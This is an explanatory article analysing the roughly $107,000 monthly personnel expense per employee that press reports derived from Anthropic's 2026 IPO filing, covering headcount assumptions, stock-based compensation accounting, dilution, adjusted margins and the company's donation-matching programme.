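# What Anthropic spends on its employees: the figure of more than $100,000 per person per month in its 2026 IPO filing

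## What did the filing disclose, and how was the monthly figure calculated?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of AI models it sells to businesses, software developers and individual subscribers. Former OpenAI researchers led by Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it in 2021, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra.

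Before its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This document, usually a Form S-1, sets out a company's business, risks, ownership and accounts. The filing showed that Anthropic spent about $1.7 billion on its staff from July to September 2026. Reporters divided that sum by about 5,300 employees and by three months to get roughly $107,000 per person per month. This figure is an average cost to the company, and more than half of it is stock.

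### From the first filing to the first trade

In June 2026 Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC, which allows the agency's staff to review the document before investors see it. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. The same day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would list its shares on Nasdaq under the symbol "ANT" and that it had not yet set the price or the number of shares.

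The financial statements in that first filing stopped at 30 June, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, although the third quarter had ended almost four weeks before the filing. Some commentators accused Anthropic of hiding a weak quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this unlikely, because 26 days was too little time to prepare full quarterly statements to S-1 standard and the results would probably come with the next amendment.

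They came five days after he wrote, on 2 November, when Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an updated version of the whole document, known as an S-1/A. Rijo explains that a first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts, and this one added the third quarter. Every press account of the $107,000 figure traces back to this amendment.

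EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) appeared on 11 November alongside news of a preliminary price range of $70 to $78 a share. Anthropic set the final price at $83 on 18 November, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The shares opened at $111.50, and the company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The monthly figure uses none of these prices. It covers a quarter that ended seven weeks before trading began, so Anthropic had to estimate the value of the stock it includes.

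### The quarter's results

Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion between July and September, up from $11.555 billion in the previous quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. In the explanation Rijo quotes, Anthropic attributes the change mainly to expensive short-term computing and non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, and does not name staff pay as a cause.

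*Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026), an article for the Israeli technology site CTech, reports a net loss of $104.04 billion for the first nine months of the year. According to Sacra, $94.324 billion of that loss reflects changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and other financing instruments, rather than running costs such as salaries and computers, and the operating loss for the same nine months was $1.260 billion. The operating result is therefore the better figure for judging how staff costs weigh on the business.

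All of these quarterly numbers are unaudited, meaning no outside accounting firm has completed the full examination that annual accounts go through. SEC rules permit this for interim periods, and it is not a sign of trouble. The cover of Anthropic's amendment carries the standard notice that no regulator, including the SEC, has judged whether the prospectus is accurate, along with a warning that its contents may change.

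### What counts as personnel expense

The $1.7 billion is Anthropic's personnel expense, the total it spends on its employees. IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of a Business Insider report, lists salaries, bonuses, benefits, employer payroll taxes, and stock as the components. Stock was the largest, at $1.1 billion.

Accountants call that last item stock-based compensation. When a company gives an employee shares, or a right to receive shares later, in return for work, accounting rules require it to record an expense. The company pays no cash when it grants the shares, but existing shareholders bear the cost because they end up owning a slightly smaller part of the company. The size of the expense depends on what the shares were worth when the company valued them, and the employee may eventually receive more or less money than the accounts show.

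### The division

With those two inputs the arithmetic takes one line:

$1.7 billion ÷ 5,300 employees ÷ 3 months ≈ $106,900 per employee per month

This comes to about $320,800 per person for the quarter, or about $1.28 million for a year if every quarter were the same. The calculation assumes that Anthropic had 15,900 employee-months in the quarter (5,300 employees × 3 months).

Kabir's result of $106,920 is less exact than it looks because both inputs are rounded. An expense that rounds to $1.7 billion could be anywhere from $1.65 billion to $1.75 billion. With 5,300 employees, that range alone means the monthly figure could be anywhere from about $103,800 to $110,100.

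The other press accounts narrow the range. Business Insider, as relayed by IT之家, put the expense at "more than" $1.7 billion and the cost per person at more than $322,000 for the quarter. Multiplying the per-person figure by 5,300 gives an expense of just under $1.71 billion, or about $107,300 per employee-month. Anthropic reported personnel expense of $3.152 billion for January to June, according to EconoTimes, so adding $1.71 billion brings the nine-month total to about $4.86 billion. IT之家 gives $4.8 billion, apparently truncated rather than rounded, since the same article puts the expense at 15% of revenue. On revenue of $33.242 billion, $4.86 billion is 14.6%, which rounds to 15%, while $4.8 billion would be 14.4%. The three published numbers are therefore consistent, and "about $107,000" fairly describes the result of the division.

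Anthropic almost certainly did not publish a cost per employee itself. Kabir lists the $106,920 among the "striking details" of the filing, but it is the result of dividing $1.7 billion by 5,300 employees and 3 months, rounded to the nearest ten dollars. Anthropic's accountants would have started from the unrounded expense and reached a different figure, as Business Insider did. Two outlets published slightly different figures on the same day, which suggests that each reporter did the division separately. Neither Kabir nor IT之家 quotes a sentence from the filing that contains a cost per person. The per-employee measure that Anthropic does publish is for revenue.

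### "Wages" and "compensation"

The figure spread quickly, but reports used different terms for it. On 3 November, Hale (2026) wrote on the technology site TechRadar, in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, that "wages" were costing Anthropic this much per person per month. The line beneath the headline used the broader word "personnel". On the same day, Kabir wrote of an "average monthly compensation cost".

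The TechRadar headline is wrong to call the figure "wages", which ordinarily means the money on an employee's payslip. Most of the quarter's personnel expense was stock, which employees don't receive as cash when the company records the expense. Part of the rest went on benefits such as insurance, and part on the employer's payroll taxes. The accounts therefore don't show that the average employee received more than $100,000 in cash every month, as a reader of the headline would assume.

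"Compensation" is a better label because it normally includes stock and benefits, though it still doesn't cover the payroll taxes. The most accurate label is "average personnel expense per employee."

### Which headcount to divide by

The denominator is a larger problem. Anthropic employed 5,300 people on 30 September, the last day of the quarter, but the $1.7 billion built up over all three months. Someone who joined on 15 September added only two weeks of salary and stock expense to that total, but counts in the 5,300 as much as someone employed since 1 July. When a company is hiring fast, its closing headcount exceeds its average headcount, so dividing by the closing figure understates the cost per employee.

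How far the press's figure understates the cost per employee depends on how many people worked at Anthropic in July and August. EconoTimes reports two headcounts from the filing, roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, but none for June. If headcount averaged 4,900 over the quarter, the cost was about $115,600 per employee per month, some 8% above the press's figure.

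If Anthropic added the same number of people every month between the two dates, it would have had about 4,670 employees at the end of June and an average of about 4,990 over the quarter. If it instead grew by the same percentage every month, about 8.6%, it would have had about 4,130 at the end of June and an average of about 4,690 over the quarter.

Steady percentage growth clearly fits a press report from the middle of the period better than equal monthly additions do. Fortune (2025) put the staff at about 2,300 in early December 2025. Steady percentage growth would have produced about 2,350 people by then, while equal monthly additions would have produced about 3,250. This does not settle the matter, because the Fortune figure is a single round number and hiring may have slowed or sped up over the summer of 2026.

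| Assumption about staff in July–September 2026 | Average headcount | Cost per employee-month | Annual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closing count for the whole quarter (the press's method) | 5,300 | $106,900 | $1.28 million |
| Same number of people added each month since 2024 | 4,990 | $113,600 | $1.36 million |
| Round-number illustration | 4,900 | $115,600 | $1.39 million |
| Same percentage growth each month since 2024 | 4,690 | $120,800 | $1.45 million |

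All the values in the table are calculated from the rounded $1.7 billion. The cost per person per month was probably between $113,000 and $121,000, with the upper end more likely. The headline figure is therefore a low estimate of what Anthropic recorded per person.

The figure also depends on which quarter is used. In the first half of 2026, personnel expense averaged $1.576 billion a quarter, only about 7% less than in the third quarter, when Anthropic had far more employees. Dividing the first-half expense by the two estimates of June headcount gives about $112,000 or $127,000 per person per month, compared with $106,900 for the third quarter by the same method. Unless Anthropic already had more than about 4,900 employees in June, the cost per person fell over the summer. A reporter who did the calculation a week earlier, from the first filing, would probably have gotten a higher figure.

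### What an average can show

Even with a perfect headcount, the result would be a mean, which is a poor guide to the typical employee when pay is very unequal, as it is at AI companies. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Much smaller packages could also skew Anthropic's mean. If 100 of its 5,300 employees each accounted for $5 million of expense in the quarter, they would make up less than 2% of the staff and $500 million of the cost. The other 5,200 would average about $77,000 a month, and the mean for the whole company would still be $106,900.

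The invented example of 100 people shows why an average cannot show how widely high pay is shared. The same total could come from high pay across the board or from moderate pay plus a few enormous stock awards. In the CTech article, Kabir reads the prospectus as a sign that very large sums are "not limited to a handful" of famous recruitment deals. That may well be true, but the average does not establish it. A median, the amount that half the staff fall below, would separate the two cases, but the press accounts do not include one.

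The mean also combines very different jobs and locations. In late 2025 Fortune described Anthropic as hiring large numbers of salespeople, customer support engineers and marketing staff alongside its researchers. The company had recently opened offices in Paris and Tokyo and announced others in Munich, Seoul and Bengaluru. A support engineer in Bengaluru and a senior researcher in San Francisco each count as one employee in the 5,300. EconoTimes doesn't break the total down by function, so readers can't use it to calculate what a researcher or a salesperson costs.

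*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), a study the company published about its own workforce, found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of its technical hiring as the use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, spread through the company. By August, the agents that employees worked with interactively ran for six hours for every hour of human work. Fewer juniors among the new hires would raise the average cost even if nobody's pay changed. The 5,300 figure doesn't include the agents' hours, and personnel expense presumably doesn't either, since running a model is a computing cost.

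### From 940 employees to 5,300

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's personnel expense in the first half of 2026 was 486% higher than a year earlier, and that the company linked the increases in both stock-based and cash compensation to headcount growth. The expense multiplied by almost 5.9 in twelve months, but headcount took 21 months, from the end of 2024 to 30 September 2026, to multiply by about 5.6. The cost per person must therefore have risen as well.

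The speed of the hiring is a little surprising because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had deliberately slowed hiring to protect quality, after growing from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year. "Talent density beats talent mass," he said, according to Contrary Research, a firm that profiles private companies. IT之家 reports that the S-1 contains nearly the same slogan. By the time of the filing, Anthropic had more than five times as many employees, though it was still small next to the companies investors were comparing it with, such as Meta, which has about 67,000 employees according to the same article.

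Older headcounts need care, because they conflict with one another and in places with the filing. For 2023 the spread is wide:

- Fortune gave about 500 employees in late 2023.
- A second article in Fortune gave fewer than 200 for the same period, though both articles agree on about 2,300 for late 2025.
- Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported a rise from 85 at the start of that year to 300.

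The figure of 300 has the best support because it matches the starting point Amodei gave a year later. His figure of 950 for November 2024 is also close to the filing's 940 for the end of December.

Contrary Research's own count for 2025 fits the other figures less well. The firm reports 1,097 employees, an increase of 471% since 2022. If Anthropic had grown steadily, it would have passed 1,097 in about February 2025, so the number may be right for the first weeks of the year, but it is less than half of what Fortune reported that December. The percentage implies about 190 employees in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with Pasricha's figure of 85 at the start of 2023.

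Differences of this kind are normal for private companies. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database on AI developers, warns that a headcount reported on a given day may be months old. It fills gaps in its own estimates by assuming that staff numbers kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. For a company growing by more than 8% a month, a three-month-old count is too low by about a fifth. Where the filing gives a figure, it should replace the older ones.

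### Revenue per employee

Anthropic does report revenue per employee, which was more than $6.6 million for the twelve months to 30 September 2026, up from $1.4 million for the previous twelve months, according to EconoTimes. EconoTimes adds that this is a company-wide ratio and does not show what individuals earn. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, another Chinese account of the Business Insider report, compares Anthropic's figure with estimates of $3.2 million for Meta and $2.5 million for Google.

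Anthropic's ratio can be reproduced from revenue figures that Sacra takes from the filing. The company had revenue of $4.585 billion in 2025, including $2.545 billion in the first nine months, and $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was therefore about $35.28 billion. Dividing that by 5,300 employees gives $6.66 million, so Anthropic used the closing headcount, as the reporters did for costs. This lowers the revenue figure per person more than it lowers the cost figure, because the headcount includes people hired over the year after the first month's revenue came in. Steady percentage growth would put the average staff over those twelve months at about 3,400, and the ratio would then exceed $10 million.

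The year-earlier figure also allows a rough estimate of the headcount in September 2025. Dividing revenue for the first nine months of that year by $1.4 million gives roughly 1,800 employees, and including the missing quarter would raise that estimate somewhat. The steady growth path gives about 1,970 for that date.

Comparisons with other companies need caution. Epoch AI notes that revenue per employee depends heavily on the industry, and that financial firms can reach far higher values than labour-intensive businesses. Sources can also differ for the same company. Epoch AI got revenue per employee of $5.1 million for the chipmaker Nvidia from the annual report, and $4.4 million from the business magazine Forbes.

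In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was about $3.2 million per employee and its personnel expense about $0.32 million, a ratio of ten to one regardless of which headcount is used. Several accounts of the filing put a yearly cost of well over $1 million per employee next to yearly revenue of $6.6 million per employee, which suggests a ratio of about five to one. That comparison is misleading because the cost is one quarter's expense multiplied by four, while the revenue covers a whole year, most of it from months when Anthropic was a much smaller business. In 2023, IT之家 reports, Anthropic's personnel expense was more than twice its revenue.

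## How much of the cost is stock rather than cash?

Stock made up about 65% of Anthropic's personnel expense in the third quarter, based on the $1.1 billion in stock compensation that IT之家 reports, citing Business Insider. The remaining $600 million or so covered cash pay, benefits and payroll taxes.

Spread over the 15,900 employee-months behind the press's figure, that comes to about $69,200 in stock and $37,700 in everything else. Both amounts rise if the divisor is an estimate of average headcount instead of the closing count:

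| Headcount assumption | Stock per employee-month | Everything else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,300 (closing count) | $69,200 | $37,700 | $106,900 |
| 4,990 (equal monthly additions) | $73,500 | $40,100 | $113,600 |
| 4,690 (steady percentage growth) | $78,200 | $42,600 | $120,800 |

These figures all come from rounded inputs. An expense that rounds to $1.1 billion could be between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion, so the stock share could be from 61% to 68%.

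The "everything else" column is the closest figure to cash pay, but it is higher than gross pay because it includes insurance and employer taxes. Divided by the closing headcount, it comes to about $450,000 per employee a year, or about $37,500 a month. That average is very high for a company that employs support engineers and salespeople as well as researchers, but it is little more than a third of the monthly sum that TechRadar called wages in its headline.

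### Checking the $1.1 billion against the profit figures

The $1.1 billion is rounded and second-hand, but Anthropic's profit figures offer a separate check. Besides its ordinary operating result, the company reports an adjusted operating margin, which according to Sacra leaves out stock-based compensation and non-cash charitable contributions. This margin was 15% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Working backwards from it gives an estimate of the stock expense:

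1. An adjusted margin of 15% on revenue of $16.956 billion is an adjusted profit of about $2.54 billion.
2. The actual operating result was a loss of $567 million, so the costs that Anthropic left out came to about $3.11 billion.
3. About $2.0 billion of that was donation matching, Anthropic's programme of giving its own stock to charities alongside stock its employees donate.
4. That leaves about $1.11 billion for stock-based compensation.

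A margin that rounds to 15% could be between 14.5% and 15.5%, which changes the adjusted profit by up to $85 million either way. The donation figure could be off by another $50 million, so the estimate ranges from about $0.98 billion to $1.25 billion, with Business Insider's number near the middle. The estimate would be too high if Anthropic also left out charitable gifts other than the matching, but it is so close to Business Insider's number that any such gifts can't have exceeded about $200 million.

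Before the amendment, Mowshowitz cited a Bloomberg report of an 11% adjusted margin on revenue of $16.8 billion. With those figures, the same four steps would leave only about $0.4 billion for stock. The filing's 15% margin supersedes the 11% and fits the reported $1.1 billion.

### The first half of 2026

Stock also accounts for most of the growth in staff costs. Personnel expense in the first half of 2026 was $3.152 billion, 486% higher than a year earlier, which implies an increase of about $2.61 billion from about $540 million. Anthropic attributed $1.9 billion of the increase to stock-based compensation and $510 million to cash compensation, according to EconoTimes. The remaining $200 million or so is probably benefits and payroll taxes.

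The press accounts do not give total stock expense for the first half, but a range can be worked out from the $1.9 billion increase over a year earlier. The total was at least $1.9 billion, if Anthropic recorded no stock expense in the earlier period, and at most about $2.4 billion, if all $540 million of that period's personnel expense was stock. Stock was therefore between 60% and 77% of personnel expense for the half-year, compared with 65% in the third quarter. Over the nine months, it came to roughly $3.0 billion to $3.5 billion, out of personnel expense of about $4.86 billion.

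Headcount growth, the reason Anthropic gave, explains only part of the increase. If the workforce grew steadily by about 8.6% a month, it would have multiplied by about 2.7 in a year, so the cost per person roughly doubled. Since stock made up nearly three-quarters of the increase, the most likely reason the cost per person rose is that stock awards became larger or more valuable.

### Did staff costs fall in the third quarter?

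The third quarter's expense of about $1.71 billion was above the average of the first two quarters, but it may have been below the second quarter's. Anthropic was hiring fast, so the second quarter's expense must have been higher than the first's. If it was also higher than $1.71 billion, the expense fell in the third quarter while the number of employees rose.

The second quarter's profit figures limit how much of the cost could have been stock. An adjusted margin of 19% on revenue of $11.555 billion is about $2.20 billion, while the ordinary operating profit was $974 million. The adjusted figure therefore leaves out about $1.22 billion of costs, or at most $1.28 billion allowing for rounding, so stock expense can't have been more than $1.28 billion. Cash pay and the other costs were probably no higher than the third quarter's total of about $600 million, because Anthropic had fewer employees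 in the second quarter. Together these limits put the second quarter's personnel expense between $1.58 billion and $1.9 billion.

A central estimate splits the first-half expense into about $1.38 billion for the first quarter and $1.77 billion for the second, assuming it grew as fast as the workforce, by about 28%.

| Period | Revenue | Personnel expense | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
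| January–June 2025 | $1.163 billion | $0.54 billion (calculated) | 46% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.731 billion | about $1.38 billion (estimate) | 29% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.555 billion | about $1.77 billion (estimate) | 15% |
| July–September 2026 | $16.956 billion | about $1.71 billion | 10% |

The total was probably flat or slightly lower in the third quarter, though a rise of up to 8% is also possible. Even an 8% rise would have been slower than staff growth over the summer, which was between 13% and 28% on the two hiring paths.

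If the total did fall, stock must be the reason, since salaries and benefits rise with the number of people on the payroll. One possible cause is the tender offer of February 2026, in which current and former employees could sell shares to investors. Sacra puts its size at $5 billion to $6 billion. When a company arranges such a sale and the buyers pay more than the accounting value of the employees' shares, accounting rules can require the company to record the excess as pay. Such a charge would have raised costs in the first half but not afterward.

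The other possible explanation is a delay in recording newer awards. Some private companies grant stock that employees can keep only if the company goes public, and they record no expense for it until that happens. If Anthropic gave such awards to the people it hired in 2026, thousands of new employees would have added little to the third quarter's stock expense.

### How a stock award becomes an expense

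Large private technology companies usually award stock as restricted stock units (RSUs). An RSU is a promise to give an employee a share once stated conditions are met. For example, a company might grant a new engineer 100,000 RSUs when each share is worth $40.

The company first values the award, which at $40 a share has a grant-date fair value of $4 million. A public company can use its stock market price, but a private one has to estimate the price, usually with the help of an outside valuation firm. Its ordinary shares are often valued below the price that investors pay for preferred shares, which carry extra rights.

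The engineer earns ownership of the shares over a set period of work, four years in this example. This is called vesting. Someone who leaves early normally loses the unvested shares, and the company reverses any expense it has recorded for them.

The company then spreads the $4 million over the period in which the engineer earns it. If time is the only condition, the simplest method is an equal amount each month:

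$4,000,000 ÷ 48 months ≈ $83,300 per month

The company records this amount as an expense, which lowers its profit, and adds the same amount to the part of shareholders' equity that represents stock it has issued or promised.

The expense is normally based on the grant-date value, whatever happens to the share price afterward. If the shares double to $80 by the time they vest, the engineer receives stock worth $8 million, and if they halve, $2 million, but the company records a total expense of $4 million either way. A quarter's stock expense is therefore based on a mix of past share prices, one for each date on which the company made a grant that is still vesting.

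The example is close in size to Anthropic's average. Stock expense for the quarter was $1.1 billion, or about $207,500 for each of 5,300 employees. If every award vested evenly over four years, or 16 quarters, that would mean an average of about $3.3 million of stock per employee, valued at the grant date. As with the headline figure, a few very large awards could account for much of this.

### When the award depends on a stock market listing

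The same award could have a second condition, requiring the company to go public as well as the engineer to work for four years. Private companies like this arrangement because employees owe income tax when they receive shares, and before a listing they may be unable to sell any to pay it.

Accountants treat the listing as a performance condition, so a company records no expense for the award until it considers the listing probable. In US practice, companies don't consider a listing probable until it has happened. An engineer could therefore work for years under this award before the listing without adding anything to the stock expense.

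Suppose the listing comes 18 months after the grant. The company must then record a catch-up charge, which is the expense for the 18 months already worked, all at once. On an even monthly schedule, the charge would be $1.5 million (18 months at $83,300). But the rules allow an even schedule only when time is the sole condition. If an award also has a performance condition, the company must treat each portion that vests on its own date as a separate award, which moves more of the expense into the early years.

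If a quarter of the award vests at the end of each year, the catch-up works out as follows:

| Portion of the award | Full vesting period | Share earned after 18 months | Expense at listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First $1 million | 12 months | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| Second $1 million | 24 months | 75% | $750,000 |
| Third $1 million | 36 months | 50% | $500,000 |
| Fourth $1 million | 48 months | 37.5% | $375,000 |
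| Total | | | $2,625,000 |

The company records $2.625 million on the day of the listing and the other $1.375 million over the next 30 months, in shrinking monthly amounts. The listing condition doesn't change the four-year total of $4 million, only when the company records it. A calculation of this engineer's monthly cost before the listing would include no stock, while the expense for the quarter of the listing would include more than $2.6 million of it.

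A large part of Anthropic's stock awards must have vested with time alone, or on conditions that employees could meet before the listing. Anthropic recorded $1.1 billion of stock expense in a quarter that ended seven weeks before its shares began trading, and awards that depended on the listing would have added nothing to that expense. The February tender offer is further evidence, because employees could sell only stock they already owned.

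Some awards may still have carried the condition, and press accounts of the filing do not describe the terms. Any catch-up charge would fall in the fourth quarter, when trading began. It would not change the third quarter's $1.7 billion, but would mean that this figure omitted stock employees were already working for. The results for October to December will show whether there was a catch-up charge, because it would make stock-based compensation grow far faster than staff.

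Companies also disclose their unrecognised expense, which is the cost of granted awards that they have not yet recorded. The coverage of Anthropic's filing does not give this number either, but it can be roughly estimated. In a workforce growing by 8.6% a month, the average employee has been there for about a year. With four-year awards, about three-quarters of the average award would still be unrecorded, or about $13 billion across the company if the average award is $3.3 million. This estimate assumes one award per person and no listing condition, and the true figure would be higher if either assumption is wrong.

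### Who pays for the stock

Stock awards dilute existing shareholders, meaning that each owns a smaller percentage of the company. If an investor owns 100 of a company's 1,000 shares and the company issues 10 new shares to its staff, the investor's stake falls from 10% to about 9.9%, and so does their claim on future profits. The investor gains only if the employees' work raises the company's value by more than 1%, the increase in the number of shares.

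The share of Anthropic that this stock represents depends heavily on when the company made the awards. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra. At that valuation, $1.1 billion of stock per quarter is about 0.11% of the company, or less than 0.5% a year.

That is probably too low, because the expense is based on what the shares were worth when they were granted, and Anthropic was worth far less when it made many of the grants. At the $183 billion valuation of September 2025, the same $1.1 billion would have bought about 0.6% of the company, or 2.4% over four such quarters. The true rate is likely between the two estimates, although it would be pushed up by awards from before September 2025 and by any gap between the accounting value of employees' shares and the price investors paid.

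For scale, Anthropic planned to sell 801,351,354 new shares in its IPO at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began. EconoTimes reported a target valuation of $1.02 trillion. At those prices, that implies 13 billion to 15 billion shares in total, so the new shares would make up about 6% of the company. Existing shareholders planned to sell another 23.6 million shares, which would not dilute anyone because those shares already exist.

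The listing therefore diluted shareholders more than a year of staff awards, but it happened once and brought in cash. Staff awards continue every year, and shareholders get the employees' work in return.

The same document describes a new Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. Holders can vote on certain limited matters, but the stock carries no economic rights, such as a claim on profits, so it isn't a form of pay and doesn't add to the dilution described here.

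### Should stock count when judging Anthropic's profit?

Under ordinary accounting rules, Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter was about minus 3%. On the adjusted measure, which excludes stock pay and the charitable charges, it was plus 15%. The two operating results differ by $3.1 billion, of which roughly $2 billion is donations and $1.1 billion is stock.

The main argument for leaving stock out of costs is that a company fails when it can't pay its bills, and stock awards don't use up cash. Sacra gives operating cash flow of $6.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026, when Anthropic recorded an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Mowshowitz gives cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half. If both figures measure the same thing, third-quarter cash flow was about $2.7 billion, much closer to the adjusted profit of $2.54 billion than to the reported loss of $567 million.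 The adjusted figure is therefore more useful to a lender who wants to know whether Anthropic can meet next year's payments.

Another argument for excluding stock expense is that its timing can distort comparisons. A catch-up charge can put several years of expense into one quarter, making the business look much worse than it did the quarter before. Two companies with identical staff can also report very different expenses, because stock is valued on the date it is granted and one company may have made its grants before its share price rose.

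Stock is still pay. If Anthropic had paid its employees $1.1 billion in cash salaries in the third quarter instead of $1.1 billion in stock, its recorded costs and ordinary operating loss would have been the same, but its adjusted profit would have fallen from $2.54 billion to about $1.44 billion. Adjusted profit is therefore a poor guide to what employees cost, because it changes when the company merely changes how it pays them.

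Warren Buffett made a version of this argument in his 1992 letter to the shareholders of Berkshire Hathaway, his investment company. He argued that stock options are a form of compensation and that compensation is an expense. Companies then often left the cost of options out of their profit figures. US accounting rules now require them to record it, and the dispute has moved to the adjusted figures that companies publish alongside their official results.

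The same objection applies to non-cash donations, the other large item that Anthropic leaves out. Weinberg's headline, *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, presents them as a cost to shareholders, and employee stock is the same kind of cost. The case for excluding the donations is stronger, because Anthropic can run its models without matching gifts. But it has to pay its engineers, and without stock it would have to offer them far more cash.

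The case for counting stock as part of what employees cost is clearly stronger than the case against. The recorded expense may even understate what shareholders give up. Sacra's figures for the funding rounds imply that the share price rose about 4.5-fold between September 2025 and May 2026, so stock recorded at $4 million in the autumn could have been worth around $18 million by the spring.

Anthropic also leaves stock out of comparisons unrelated to profit. Neely (2026) reports in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* that the company told investors that in April 2026 the monthly value of its staff's use of Claude, at list prices, first exceeded its monthly personnel expense excluding stock compensation. By the limits worked out above, that expense averaged between $120 million and $210 million a month in the first half of the year. With stock it averaged about $525 million, so including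 stock would have at least doubled the amount that staff use had to exceed in April. Staff use may well have passed the higher amount later in the year, since Neely reports that its value grew more than 250 times between January and September.

Leaving stock out can make the trend in Anthropic's profitability look worse. The adjusted margin, which excludes stock, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. If stock counts as a cost and only the $2.0 billion of donation matching is excluded, the third quarter's margin was about 8.5%. The second quarter's ordinary margin was 8.4%, so profitability hardly changed unless that quarter also included charitable charges, which would raise its margin on the same basis. Computing took a larger share of revenue in the third quarter and stock took a smaller one, but the adjusted margin reflects only the increase in computing.

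## Which staff-related costs does the figure leave out?

The biggest staff-related cost outside the $107,000 figure is donation matching. It cost Anthropic $2.0 billion in the third quarter, more than the $1.7 billion the company spent on personnel. Nolan puts total operating expenses for the quarter at $17.5 billion, so matching made up about 11% and personnel about 10%. Without the match, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss of $567 million.

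### How the match works

When employees donate Anthropic shares, the company matches the gift with its own shares. For people who joined in 2024 or earlier, it gives three shares for each one they donate, on up to half of their stock. For later hires, it gives one share for each one they donate, on up to a quarter of their stock. The co-founders are reportedly not eligible.

To attract applicants, Anthropic advertised the match at three-for-one on its job board in 2022 and later at one-for-one on its careers page. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) takes the same two ratios from plan documents filed with the S-1 and reports that about half of the staff take part.

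The older three-for-one terms cover few employees but most of the pledged stock. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at most 18% of its current 5,300 can be on those terms. According to Canelakes, TechCrunch estimated that at $95 a share, employees' pledges were worth about $23 billion and Anthropic would have to add about $53 billion in matching stock. That is an average of 2.3 matching shares for each pledged share, which would require about 65% of the pledged stock to come from people on the older terms.

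Donated shares often go first into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor later recommends grants. Anthropic works with providers of these funds, including Daffy, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Canelakes notes that donor-advised funds don't have to pay out money each year, so a working charity may receive the money long after Anthropic has recorded the cost.

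AsiaOne reports that the matching shares are Class N stock. Anthropic's amendment gives this class the same rights as the Class A shares sold in the IPO, except that Class N normally has no vote and generally converts to Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer. The match therefore reduces other shareholders' ownership stake as soon as Anthropic issues the shares, but reduces their voting power only when the charity sells them.

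### One employee's gift

Take an engineer who owns 100,000 Anthropic shares and gives away 10,000 of them when each is worth $83, the IPO price. The result depends on when the engineer joined:

| | Joined in 2024 or earlier | Joined later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the engineer's gift | $830,000 | $830,000 |
| Shares Anthropic adds | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Charge in Anthropic's accounts | $2,490,000 | $830,000 |
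| Total for charity | $3,320,000 | $1,660,000 |
| Most shares the engineer could give with a match | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The charge covers only the shares Anthropic adds. The engineer's own 10,000 shares were already in personnel expense, because Anthropic recorded them as stock-based compensation while the engineer was earning them, and giving them away doesn't change that.

Anthropic pays no cash in either case. The other shareholders' stakes are diluted instead, though only slightly by any one gift. At the IPO price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting both issued and promised shares. At that valuation, someone with $1 million of stock would lose about $1.66 to the larger of the two matches and about $1,300 to the whole third-quarter charge. The loss from the whole charge would be about $2,100 at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. If TechCrunch's estimate is right, all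 the matches together would come to about 3% of the company.

### Adding the match to the monthly figure

The $2.0 billion cannot be part of personnel expense, because it is larger than the total for that expense. In the amendment, as Rijo quotes it, Anthropic also lists the "non-cash charges related to our donation matching program" as a separate cause of the quarter's loss.

A partial overlap is also unlikely, because stock pay of $1.1 billion and matching of $2.0 billion add up to almost exactly the $3.11 billion that Anthropic left out of its adjusted profit. If the $1.1 billion included some of the matching shares, the excluded costs would be noticeably lower.

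Adding the match to the press's calculation more than doubles the result:

($1.7 billion + $2.0 billion) ÷ 15,900 employee-months ≈ $233,000 per employee-month

The figure would be about $247,000 or $263,000, depending on which estimate of average headcount is used. The match alone comes to about $126,000 per employee per month. Only about half of the staff take part, so the match averages roughly $755,000 per participant for the quarter. The average among those who gave is higher if some participants gave nothing between July and September.

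### Does the match belong in the cost of an employee?

The argument for including the donation match is that people get it only by working at Anthropic. Its size depends on when they joined and how much stock they have earned, much as other benefits depend on seniority and salary. Anthropic advertised the match to job applicants, and someone who already planned to give away half of their stock might well have preferred the three-for-one match to a higher salary. Companies that match employees' retirement contributions count that as a staff cost, and shareholders bear the cost of the donation match just as they do with stock pay.

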